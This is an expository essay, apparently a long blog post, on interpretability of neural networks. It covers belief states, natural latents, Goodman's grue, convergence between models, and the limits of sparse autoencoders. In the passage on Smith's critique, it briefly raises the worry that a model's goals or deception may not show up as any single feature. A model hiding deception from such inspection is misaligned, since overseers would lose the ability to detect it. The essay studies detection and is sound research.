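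Evidence without such interventions is weaker. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compared trained and untrained transformers and found that, on easy sources, the untrained network already showed nearly the same transitions between states as the trained one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studied language models trained to infer a user's flight preferences. It reports that probabilities for those preferences can be read from the middle layers onwards, but that this can't show whether the model's choices depend on those probabilities.

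### The argument from sufficiency

A general reason to expect such variables is that, to predict as well as possible, a network must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures, even if they lead to the same next token. It gains nothing by distinguishing pasts that lead to the same futures, so the most compact summary that keeps all the predictive information groups pasts only by what follows them. This grouping doesn't depend on human vocabulary, so people may not have words for the groups.

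Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same group, or causal state, if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. They prove that these groups are the smallest set sufficient for optimal prediction. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* adds that a sufficient summary of the past allows optimal prediction under any reasonable measure of error.

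*What Is a Macrostate* applies the same idea to physics, where a description such as temperature, volume and composition groups microscopic states. But entropy alone is not a sufficient summary of a gas. The mixed gases at 300 K and the unmixed ones at 476 K have equal entropy but very different futures. By this argument, it would be useful for a network to track temperature and composition, and to compute entropy only if some prediction depends on it. One such prediction is which of two snapshots of a sealed, insulated container came first. Entropy never falls in such a container, apart from tiny fluctuations, so a network could order the snapshots by comparing their entropies, whatever had changed between them.

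Sufficiency determines what information a network needs, but not how the network stores it. The log-odds of coin 1, ln(0.74/0.26) or about 1.05, carries the same information as the probability 0.74. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the exclusive-or source perfectly without storing its belief states linearly. A transformer can also look back at earlier tokens, so it needs a running summary less than a network that carries only its current state forward does. Real language models are also imperfect predictors. The full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than they have, so they must compress it or leave parts out.

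The argument thus leaves open whether the variables will be familiar, and in some experiments they are not. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary networks on sources that no finite set of hidden states can reproduce. One of these sources can be described compactly as a qubit, the unit of memory in a quantum computer, although the data were plain sequences of tokens. The networks' activations matched the qubit's possible states, which here form a disc, better than they matched an approximation based on the last three tokens. Nobody could have named that variable before quantum theory. The networks also learned the belief states of another source, which has no finite quantum description either.

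Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at each token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a hidden ring, and the active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model from scratch on the text. People have no concept for a position on this ring, but a weighted sum of the smaller model's activations explained 49 percent of the variation in an ideal observer's belief about the position.

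Most of that didn't require knowledge of the ring, since a model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven directions reached 41 percent on the same documents. But only the model trained on the ring arranged the eight states in the ring's order. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted its activations best.

### Human text has human sources

A language model's variables might still be familiar concepts, because people write most of the text it learns from and choose their words according to mood, genre, grammar and subject. If those are the hidden states of the source, a good predictor will track them.

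*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers had a language model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. A weighted sum of the model's activations predicted the ratings, even though the researchers recorded the activations when the model had read only the story. The distances between emotions in the activations had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the ratings, and the layout of the ratings resembled a map of emotions that psychologists had drawn from human judgements. Changing the activations also changed the ratings. But the researchers chose the emotions in advance, so the experiment could not have found a variable that people don't recognise.

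*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of sparse-autoencoder directions whose joint activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. Levinson did not choose the concepts first. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did, which was not true of any of three random groupings. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's text. Its corners seem to represent third-, first- and second-person writing, though the second-person corner was hard to confirm.

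That is a familiar distinction, and most of the other candidates also got grammatical or stylistic labels. But the labels do not match the evidence for beliefs well. The candidate with the most consistent labels, which separated instructions, promotional text and metadata, failed the prediction test. Two of the five that passed had at least one corner that got no consistent label across repeated attempts. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

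A model may not represent even a familiar variable as a single direction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model inferred the mean and spread, and its activations followed a curved path as either one changed. The spread determines the bell curve's entropy, which is the logarithm of the spread plus a constant. Moving the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 produced predictions that, halfway, were centred on 500 but far too spread out. Moving them along the curved path mostly avoided this. The straight direction therefore changed the spread as well as the mean, so labelling it "mean" would be incomplete.

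The human origin of text is therefore a good reason to expect many familiar variables in language models, but not only familiar ones. Text also contains regularities that no writer intended or noticed, and Jerpelea's ring shows that a model can learn one from readable prose.

### Splitting a belief into parts

A belief state that looks unfamiliar as a whole may consist of familiar parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five hidden processes ran at once, and each combination of their outputs appeared as one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the tokens to indicate that there were five processes. A belief about one process consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so two numbers are enough to specify it. Five separate beliefs therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint belief about all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

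Eleven dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in the trained network's 120-dimensional activations. Each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. Larger networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint belief, gave similar results. Replacing some tokens with random ones makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so representing them separately makes predictions worse. The networks still separated them early in training, using about ten dimensions. With enough noise, they later added more dimensions, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

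This is encouraging for attempts to take large models apart. But the parts correspond to independent processes in the data, and the researchers could name the parts only because they had built those processes. Two of the five processes were copies of the source with the qubit description, and giving a belief about that source its own plane doesn't make the belief easier to name.

Splitting also applies more naturally to the quantities a network tracks than to those it computes from them. A belief about a gas could split into one about its temperature and another about its composition, and most people would recognise both. If the network then computed entropy to decide which of two snapshots came first, it would still have a variable that depends on both temperature and composition. Describing the two parts would not explain why the network adds them in the proportions it does.

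## What makes a concept natural, and whether humans must recognise it

Whether a concept is natural depends on the world or the data, not on whether people recognise it. A concept can be both natural and recognised, only one of these, or neither. For example, there is a good reason for a network that computes entropy to combine temperature and composition in particular proportions, even if nobody studying the network has heard of entropy.

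| | People recognise it | People do not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a real regularity | Tree | Entropy before the 1860s |
| Marks no real regularity | Star sign | "A teapot, a glacier or a Tuesday" |

"Tree" is a natural concept because someone who learns that a thing is a tree can guess that it has roots, burns and will be in the same place next year. This is true even though trees do not form a single branch of evolution (oaks are more closely related to strawberries than to pines). A concept can also be natural before humans recognise it. Entropy limited the efficiency of steam engines long before Rudolf Clausius named it in 1865.

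Whether a concept is natural for a network depends on the data the network learns from. Star signs are easy to work out from birthdays but predict almost nothing else about people, so they aren't a natural concept for a network that learns from medical records. They are natural for a language model that learns from horoscopes, because horoscopes keep describing Scorpios as intense, and tracking star signs helps the model predict the next word.

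The teapot category predicts nothing beyond its own definition. People can understand it if someone explains it, but they would not guess it from examples. It is easy to mistake a natural concept for one of this kind, as Bushnaq's imagined researcher did with entropy. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites Borges's fictional classification of animals to show that sensible categories in one system can look arbitrary from another. It also notes that Russian requires speakers to choose between a word for lighter blue and a word for darker blue, where English has just "blue". A direction that separated the two shades might be obvious to a Russian speaker and puzzling to an English speaker, though both can see the difference.

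### Mixtures depend on the vocabulary

People tend to call a concept a mixture when they need several of their own concepts to define it. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much this depends on the concepts they start with. He invented two colour words, "grue" and "bleen", which work as follows if the cut-off date is the start of 2030.

| | Someone examines it before 2030 | Nobody examines it before 2030 |
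|---|---|---|
| Green thing | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue thing | Bleen | Grue |

In English, "grue" is an awkward combination of green, blue and a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" just as awkward, because they would have to define it in the same way, as "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

Goodman used grue to raise a problem about prediction. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are blue.

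The same symmetry holds in a network. Let colour be 1 for green and −1 for blue, let date be 1 for "examined before 2030" and −1 otherwise, and let grue-or-bleen be 1 for grue and −1 for bleen. Then grue-or-bleen is colour times date, and colour is grue-or-bleen times date. Each product is the exclusive-or function again, so a network needs a joint unit to compute "grue" from colour and date, and also to compute "green" from "grue" and date.

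Sums and differences behave similarly. If u = x + y and v = x − y, then x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2, so each pair can be written as combinations of the other. Even the result of the four-term test for joint units depends on which pair is treated as the inputs. The product xy needs a joint unit if the inputs are x and y, but not if they are u and v, because the identity for multiplication turns it into u²/4 − v²/4. The reverse is true of uv, which equals x² − y².

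A gas's entropy looks like a mixture of temperature and volume partly because people have thermometers but no entropy gauges. If they had gauges for entropy and volume, they would have to combine the two readings to work out the temperature. Physicists often define temperature in terms of entropy, as the energy a system gains per unit of added entropy when its volume is fixed.

So the claim that a network mixes natural concepts has no definite meaning until something other than habit picks out the natural ones.

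### What could favour one vocabulary over another

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that the world itself determines which properties are natural. On this view, a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and other properties are more natural the more simply one can define them in terms of those few. Defining "green" in terms of fundamental physics would take a long chain of steps, but defining "grue" would take that chain, a similar one for "blue" and a date. Green is therefore more natural than grue, whatever language people speak.

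This breaks the tie, but it is hard to use because nobody can write out the definition of "tree" or "sarcasm" in terms of mass and charge. The ranking also seems wrong in some cases. It counts "contains a prime number of electrons" as more natural than "tree" because its physical definition is much shorter, even though "tree" is useful every day and the other concept is useless for almost everything.

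Another proposal is to prefer whichever vocabulary gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose someone records a thousand rectangles that all have a perimeter of 20. Listing both sides takes 2,000 numbers. Listing the sum and difference of the sides takes only 1,001, because the sum is always 10. Listing sides could be just as short if the list stated once that y is 10 − x, but that rule is another way of stating the sum. If the rectangles were sheets cut from a roll of fixed width, listing sides would be shorter, because one side would always be the same. In these examples, the data determine which vocabulary gives the shorter description, whatever the person making the list is used to.

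A person who starts with the wrong words can also define better ones, and the length of the definitions matters less as the data grow. But brevity doesn't solve Goodman's problem. All the data so far come from before 2030, so they fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", and the first is as short in the language of grue and bleen as the second is in English.

Usefulness across many tasks might also favour some concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so training on more tasks should push different networks towards the same solution. This is a good argument about which information a network must keep, but a weaker one about which concepts it uses to represent that information, since any task that can be solved from x and y can also be solved from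 x + y and x − y. More tasks favour the sum only if many of them use it directly, so that computing it once saves work. The concepts favoured also depend on who chooses the tasks, since a speaker of Goodman's language might include the task of judging whether something is grue.

The remaining proposal is to look for agreement between learners. If learners that started out differently end up with the same variable, that variable is probably not an accident of one learner's history.

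### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when such agreement is guaranteed. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. In the paper's set-up, two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents to explain them. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

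Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have to do with each other. Once Λ is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that one can work out Λ from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a good example because it meets both conditions, at least approximately, while other candidates fail one of them. Suppose a gas has settled to a uniform but unknown temperature, and X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the atoms in two well-separated chunks of it. The temperature can be estimated very precisely from either chunk, to within about 0.1 percent even for a tiny chunk of a million atoms. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give practically no information about those of the other.

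| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature and the position of one atom in the first chunk | Yes | No, because the second chunk does not reveal the atom's position |
| Whether the temperature is above 350 K | No, because the chunks still share their exact temperature | Yes, except very close to 350 K |

The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. This is because both observations contain Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must account for everything the observations have in common. If Bob used temperature plus the position of one atom, Alice could recover her temperature by ignoring the atom. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

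No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice can only be sure of translating from whichever he picks if her latent can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also tolerates small errors, which matters because few real cases are exact. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match, and someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who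 knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observations and make the same predictions about them, and if Bob's latent fully explains how the observations are related. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem can't settle Goodman's problem, because someone who expects green emeralds after 2030 and someone who expects grue ones make different predictions.

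Like the argument from sufficiency, the theorem specifies the information but not how to divide it into variables. If the pair (x, y) is a natural latent, then so is (x + y, x − y), because each pair determines the other.

Sam Eisenstat's related theory, condensation, goes further by tracking which observations each latent affects. The blog post *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. Suppose two thermometers in Oslo both show the city's temperature x, two in Cairo both show y, and the two cities' temperatures are unrelated. Condensation scores a set of latents by whether any group of observations depends on more information than it needs to. With x and y as latents, each thermometer depends only on its own city's temperature. With x + y and x − y, every thermometer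 depends on both latents and therefore on information about both cities, so this choice scores worse. Condensation favours x and y because they appear separately in different parts of the data.

If every thermometer instead showed both temperatures, the symmetry would remain.

Suppose the temperature, pressure and composition of a gas are all unknown. Any chunk of the gas reveals all three, and under these theories they together form a natural latent. The entropy per litre passes the redundancy test, because any chunk reveals it too. But it fails mediation, because the chunks still share a temperature and a composition that the entropy alone doesn't determine. Entropy is therefore a function of the natural latent rather than a natural latent itself.

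### How far independently trained networks agree

Real networks are not ideal reasoners, so whether they agree is an empirical question. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow.

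To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images the vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions the language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models tended to overlap more with vision models, but the overlap was still modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,024 pairs and reported an overlap of 13.5 percent for one typical pair of models, where chance would give about 1 percent.

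*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from model size. When examples are limited, some common measures give higher scores to wider layers even if the layers are unrelated. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of captions and images, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores.

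They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the pairs agreed more on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise reports that agreement weakens as the measure requires similarities between items to match more closely.

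The agreement between vision and language models may not even be local. Koepke and colleagues measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two kinds of model share. The overlap fell from 13.5 percent in a collection of 1,024 images to 0.8 percent in one of 15 million. In the small collection, the ten images nearest to a photo of a car may have little in common with it beyond being vehicles. In the large one, a vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while a language model's might be captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 35 to 62 percent in similar tests. Agreement between vision and language was stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the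 details differently.

The case against wider convergence isn't settled either. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction for size can hide a trend. The similarity that unrelated layers reach by chance is highest in layers whose activity varies in many directions, and these need not be the layers that match best. Subtracting the highest chance score can therefore lower larger models' scores too much. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop in large collections to the finer scale of the comparison.

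The quality of the captions matters too. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports how strongly general knowledge correlated with agreement with a vision model across 21 language models. The correlation was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The best overlaps between vision and language models were a little over 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent between models of the same kind.

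### Agreement up to a rotation

Neighbour counts show whether two models arrange items alike, but not whether they use the same variables. Murphy and Brostow (2026) came closer to testing the latter in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would map one model's word directions onto another's.

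They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a language model trained only on text to the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures. They left "elephant" and "dog" out of the fitting, then took the difference between the language model's directions for those two words, rotated it, and added it to the second model's activations for a photo of a dog. The model then answered that the photo showed an elephant. Similar rotations worked both ways between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

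This is much stronger evidence of shared structure than overlapping neighbours. But if two models match only up to a rotation, the match does not show which directions either of them uses as variables. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the axes x and y into axes for their difference and sum, apart from a change of scale. Murphy and Brostow compared particular directions, but they chose them using English words and the names of image classes, so their method could not have found a shared variable that has no name.

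*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves agreement up to a rotation for one family of networks, which learn from pairs of related inputs. The networks can learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text, as long as each training pair is two observations of the same scene. This resembles natural latents, where agreement also comes from information that several observations share. Again, the guarantee doesn't extend to the choice of axes.

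### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks can converge on a distinction that no human has described, so people might lack the concept even if better evidence showed that many networks use exactly the same variable. The networks may agree because the variable is natural, or because they learned from much the same internet text with much the same methods, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the variable is natural.

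There is some evidence that people and networks represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' activity resembled activity in the brain, and others in which networks' measures of image similarity largely matched people's judgments. They suggest that brains and networks face similar tasks and data. That is plausible for everyday objects, which people see all their lives, but less so for patterns across billions of documents, which no person could read.

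Natural latents don't guarantee that people will recognise a network's concepts. The theorem applies to people only where they make the same predictions as the network and their concepts fully explain how the observations are related. Even then, it guarantees only that they have enough information to work out the network's variable, not that they have ever done so. A physicist in 1850 who knew the temperature, pressure and composition of a gas had enough information to work out how its entropy would change, but had no concept of entropy.

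## Telling the model's own variables from the researcher's labels

A researcher can calculate a quantity from a network's activations even if the network never uses that quantity. A familiar concept found in a model's activations may therefore be only the researcher's label, while the model computes with different variables.

Bushnaq illustrated this with an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture by purely geometric rules. Bushnaq expected that a sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers, using requests for many different animals, would find directions for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe".

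The sparse autoencoder's training penalty favours using few active dictionary entries. Describing a giraffe by its attributes can take fifty active entries, but a single "giraffe" entry can replace them. The penalty therefore encourages the autoencoder to learn entries for animals, regardless of how the model's later layers use the activations.

The label "giraffe" would be accurate, since the direction would be active when the network was about to draw a giraffe. But nothing in the later layers depends on whether the animal is a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A researcher who thought the network worked from a list of animals would not expect that.

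Furriness and size happen to be familiar concepts too, but the sparse autoencoder would still have produced a giraffe feature if the fifty numbers had been blends with no names.

Bushnaq argued more broadly that good summary variables can vary independently and are often all in use at once. A gas always has both a temperature and a volume, and neither determines the other. Sparse features, by contrast, tend to exclude each other, as "giraffe" excludes "elephant". A tool that looks for sparse features may therefore miss quantities like entropy, which every gas always has.

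The tool can also make the opposite mistake, reporting an odd concept when the model uses a plain one. Suppose a model has one direction for "begins with S" and a perpendicular one for "is the word *short*". A dictionary with the same two directions needs two active entries to describe "short". If the entry for "short" also includes the S direction, and the S entry stays off for that word, one active entry gives the same reconstruction. The penalty on active entries therefore favours an entry that means "begins with S, unless the word is *short*". Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" and the entry for "short" carried the spelling information instead. A researcher could easily mistake the S entry for a combined variable that the model itself uses.

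### Many tasks in one network

One reply to Bushnaq was that the drawing network is a poor guide to language models because it does only one thing. A language model does many things, but only about one on any given input. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks with fifty variables each. It then has 50,000 variables, far more than most layers have dimensions, but uses only fifty at a time. The variables are therefore sparse across all inputs, even if each is in use whenever its task comes up.

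Giving each variable its own dimension would waste space on combinations that never occur. The reply gave the example of a text that required both the height of an animal in a drawing and the mood of a Latin verb. Superposition avoids this waste by using the same dimensions for different tasks.

The size of the dictionary also matters. If each of the 1,000 tasks had 1,000 common cases, as drawing has 1,000 animals, listing them all would take a million entries. A dictionary of 100,000 entries would have room for the 50,000 variables but not for all the cases, so it might learn the variables instead, although the penalty on active entries favours the cases.

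This is a good defence of using sparse autoencoders to separate tasks, but a weaker defence of what they find within a task. Those findings depend on the dictionary size and penalty that the researcher chooses, while the network's variables do not.

### Animals and attributes in the same space

In a later example, Bushnaq imagined a language model that computes with both individual animals and their attributes. It has directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace of its activation space, and the same fifty dimensions are also directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions, for instance to link furry animals to allergies. The model also uses the size direction for houses and economies.

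A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.7, 0.7). When the text mentions a bear, the activation vector is (0.7, 0.7). One can write it as 1 × bear, or as 0.7 × size + 0.7 × furriness. Adding both descriptions together gives (1.4, 1.4), which is twice too large. In the full example, if the fᵢ are the animal directions and the gⱼ the attribute directions, then

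a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ = d₁g₁ + … + d₅₀g₅₀,

and the two sums together come to 2a.

If a researcher describes the activations by animals, the circuits for animal facts are easy to follow, but a circuit that reads size seems to have a thousand small connections, one for each animal. Describing the activations by attributes instead makes the size circuit simple, but a circuit that recalls something about cats then seems to have fifty connections. Putting all 1,050 directions into one dictionary at half strength makes the sum correct but simplifies neither kind of circuit. For example, the circuit for elephant facts would seem to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the fifty attributes.

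The two vocabularies interfere only a little. If the elephant direction has length 1, the squares of its fifty attribute coefficients add up to 1, so a typical coefficient is about 1/√50, or 0.14. Adding "pink" at full strength therefore changes the elephant reading by about 0.14. Two animals with unrelated directions interfere with each other by about the same amount.

Several people objected that "elephant" is then only a bundle of attributes. The model could not represent an elephant apart from its properties, so it could not tell a small, furry, pink elephant with no trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, the attributes are the basic units, and "elephant" is the researcher's shorthand for a common combination. One critic added that if later training gave animals a new attribute, new circuits might read a bundle that included it while old circuits kept reading the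 old one, so the label "elephant" would cover two different quantities.

Bushnaq replied that the model can add the directions for "elephant" and "pink". Circuits for elephant facts still respond, and circuits for pinkness read 1 plus whatever pinkness elephants normally have. The model can't attach arbitrary attributes this way, but it couldn't with randomly chosen animal directions either, because only a few features can be active before interference builds up. One could equally call the neurons basic, since every direction is a combination of neurons, but that would make few circuits easier to understand. Bushnaq agreed that a tool should not treat the old and new elephant bundles as one feature, but thought the same thing could happen in any model.

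The objection is right about storage, because the fifty attribute values fully determine the activation. But in this model some circuits depend on "elephant" and others on "size", so both are variables, and each is a combination of variables of the other kind. In the drawing network, only the attributes were variables.

But the two imagined networks could have exactly the same activations and differ only in the weights that read them. A method that uses only activations could not identify which concepts were the model's own. Bushnaq suspects that mixed vocabularies are common in language models, because little would push separate circuits to use the same one, but the example is a thought experiment, so it does not show how common they are.

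### From memorised cases to working parts

Chan once shared Bushnaq's criticism of sparse autoencoders but has since defended features that are not the model's own variables. In Chan's example, a network identifies blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and a researcher has studied it on twenty images. The researcher could describe the network with two properties (colour and shape), four types of object, or twenty separate images. Chan places such descriptions on a spectrum from memorised cases, through classes of inputs, to the true working parts of the computation. A sparse autoencoder might learn two features, then four, then twenty as its dictionary grows.

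Grouping inputs is often useful, as it is in software testing. If the network treats all blue eggs alike, someone can check it for errors with a few pictures of them instead of every possible one. But for some knowledge, it may be right to consider each case separately, since a model probably just memorises celebrities' birth dates.

The descriptions differ more on unfamiliar inputs. If the network really uses colour and shape, one can guess how it will treat a red cylinder, at least as far as colour goes. A list of four object types doesn't help with that guess. Chan accepts this limitation, and also thinks that the only features anyone can definitively call true working parts come from toy models trained on tasks like modular addition. Finding even those took several attempts.

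### Abilities with no variable behind them

Some labels may match nothing in the network. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that a network computes entirely by operating on directions, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. The two claims are independent, since a network could work entirely with directions that nobody understands.

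Smith argued against the idea that each direction has a clear meaning by giving the example of a counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The program depends on the counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so examples of inputs would reveal little about what it does. Smith had also studied how small language models match verbs to their nouns. Some sparse-autoencoder features simply marked a noun as singular or plural, but the inputs that activated them most suggested something narrower. A label based on those inputs would have misdescribed the feature's role in that circuit, even though it fit the examples.

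Smith used AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, to question whether directions account for the whole computation. If the program chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, its choice is stored somewhere, but the reasons may not be. It can be correct to say that the program "knows" the move is better even if no variable represents that knowledge. Smith worried that the same might be true of goals or deception, which researchers hope to detect by finding the right feature.

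In a later review of the essay, Smith regretted not saying outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. Smith argued that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must then use that feature, and this chain cannot go on for ever. Smith thought it more defensible to say that directions are the model's main internal format, whatever those directions mean, but remained sceptical of that too. The review recommends sparse autoencoders for exploring a model rather than for finding its true variables.

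The regress argument shows that a network's abilities cannot all rest on stored variables, but not how many of them do. Researchers have confirmed some stored variables, such as GPT-J's helix for a sum, by changing them. AlphaZero is also an unusual case, because its programmers wrote the search. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

### Random networks and random directions

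If readable features only reflected patterns in the data, they should also appear in a network that has learned nothing. In reply to Bushnaq, one researcher described an informal test of this on Pythia-70M, a small language model. When the researcher's team randomised the weights, most dictionary entries were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and had no visible pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the team kept only the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, the best entries responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Most of the readable features in the trained model therefore depended on what it had learned, though some simple ones needed only its trained embeddings.

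Chess gives a clearer test because the true state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues report a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of sparse autoencoders on a network trained on game records. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from an untrained network. Yet a simple classifier scored 0.89 at detecting from the untrained network whether castling was still allowed, because castling rights are closely related to the move number and the way the record is written. A researcher could therefore have labelled the direction the classifier used "castling rights", even though the network had learned nothing about chess.

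Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They froze part of each sparse autoencoder at its random starting values, or kept its directions close to them, and trained the rest on real activations. According to Shi and colleagues, these dictionaries performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly frozen or constrained |
|---|---|---|
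| A language model predicts when an entry is active from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One entry is enough to detect a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing entries changes the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's directions. Training mattered more in other tests. When researchers could use five entries to detect a concept, the gap widened to between 3 and 8 percent of the trained score. In an earlier study by Makelov and colleagues, a dictionary with frozen random directions was much worse at controlling one circuit in GPT-2.

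Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained about two thirds of the variation in the data but found only three of the directions. Another design found 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting. But a researcher working on a real model has no list of true directions to check against, and could not detect this failure from the amount of variation explained.

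People also find meaning in directions that training never produced. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons and random directions in BERT, an early language model. Shi and colleagues report that annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 82 percent of those for random directions, but in only 14 percent of sets of sentences picked at random. This is probably because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out along almost any direction resemble one another. The labels also depended on the text, and one neuron got three confident but incompatible descriptions when the sentences came from three different collections.

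Whether a direction has a readable label is therefore poor evidence of whether the model uses it.

The amount of variation along a direction can also be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, the direction with the most variation at one point in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 entries to represent it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

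### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition tries to find a model's variables from the weights that read them. It splits each table of weights into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to another. If a piece has read direction v and write direction u, it turns the activation vector a into

u(v · a).

The number v · a is a read-off, so v indicates which quantity that part of the network depends on.

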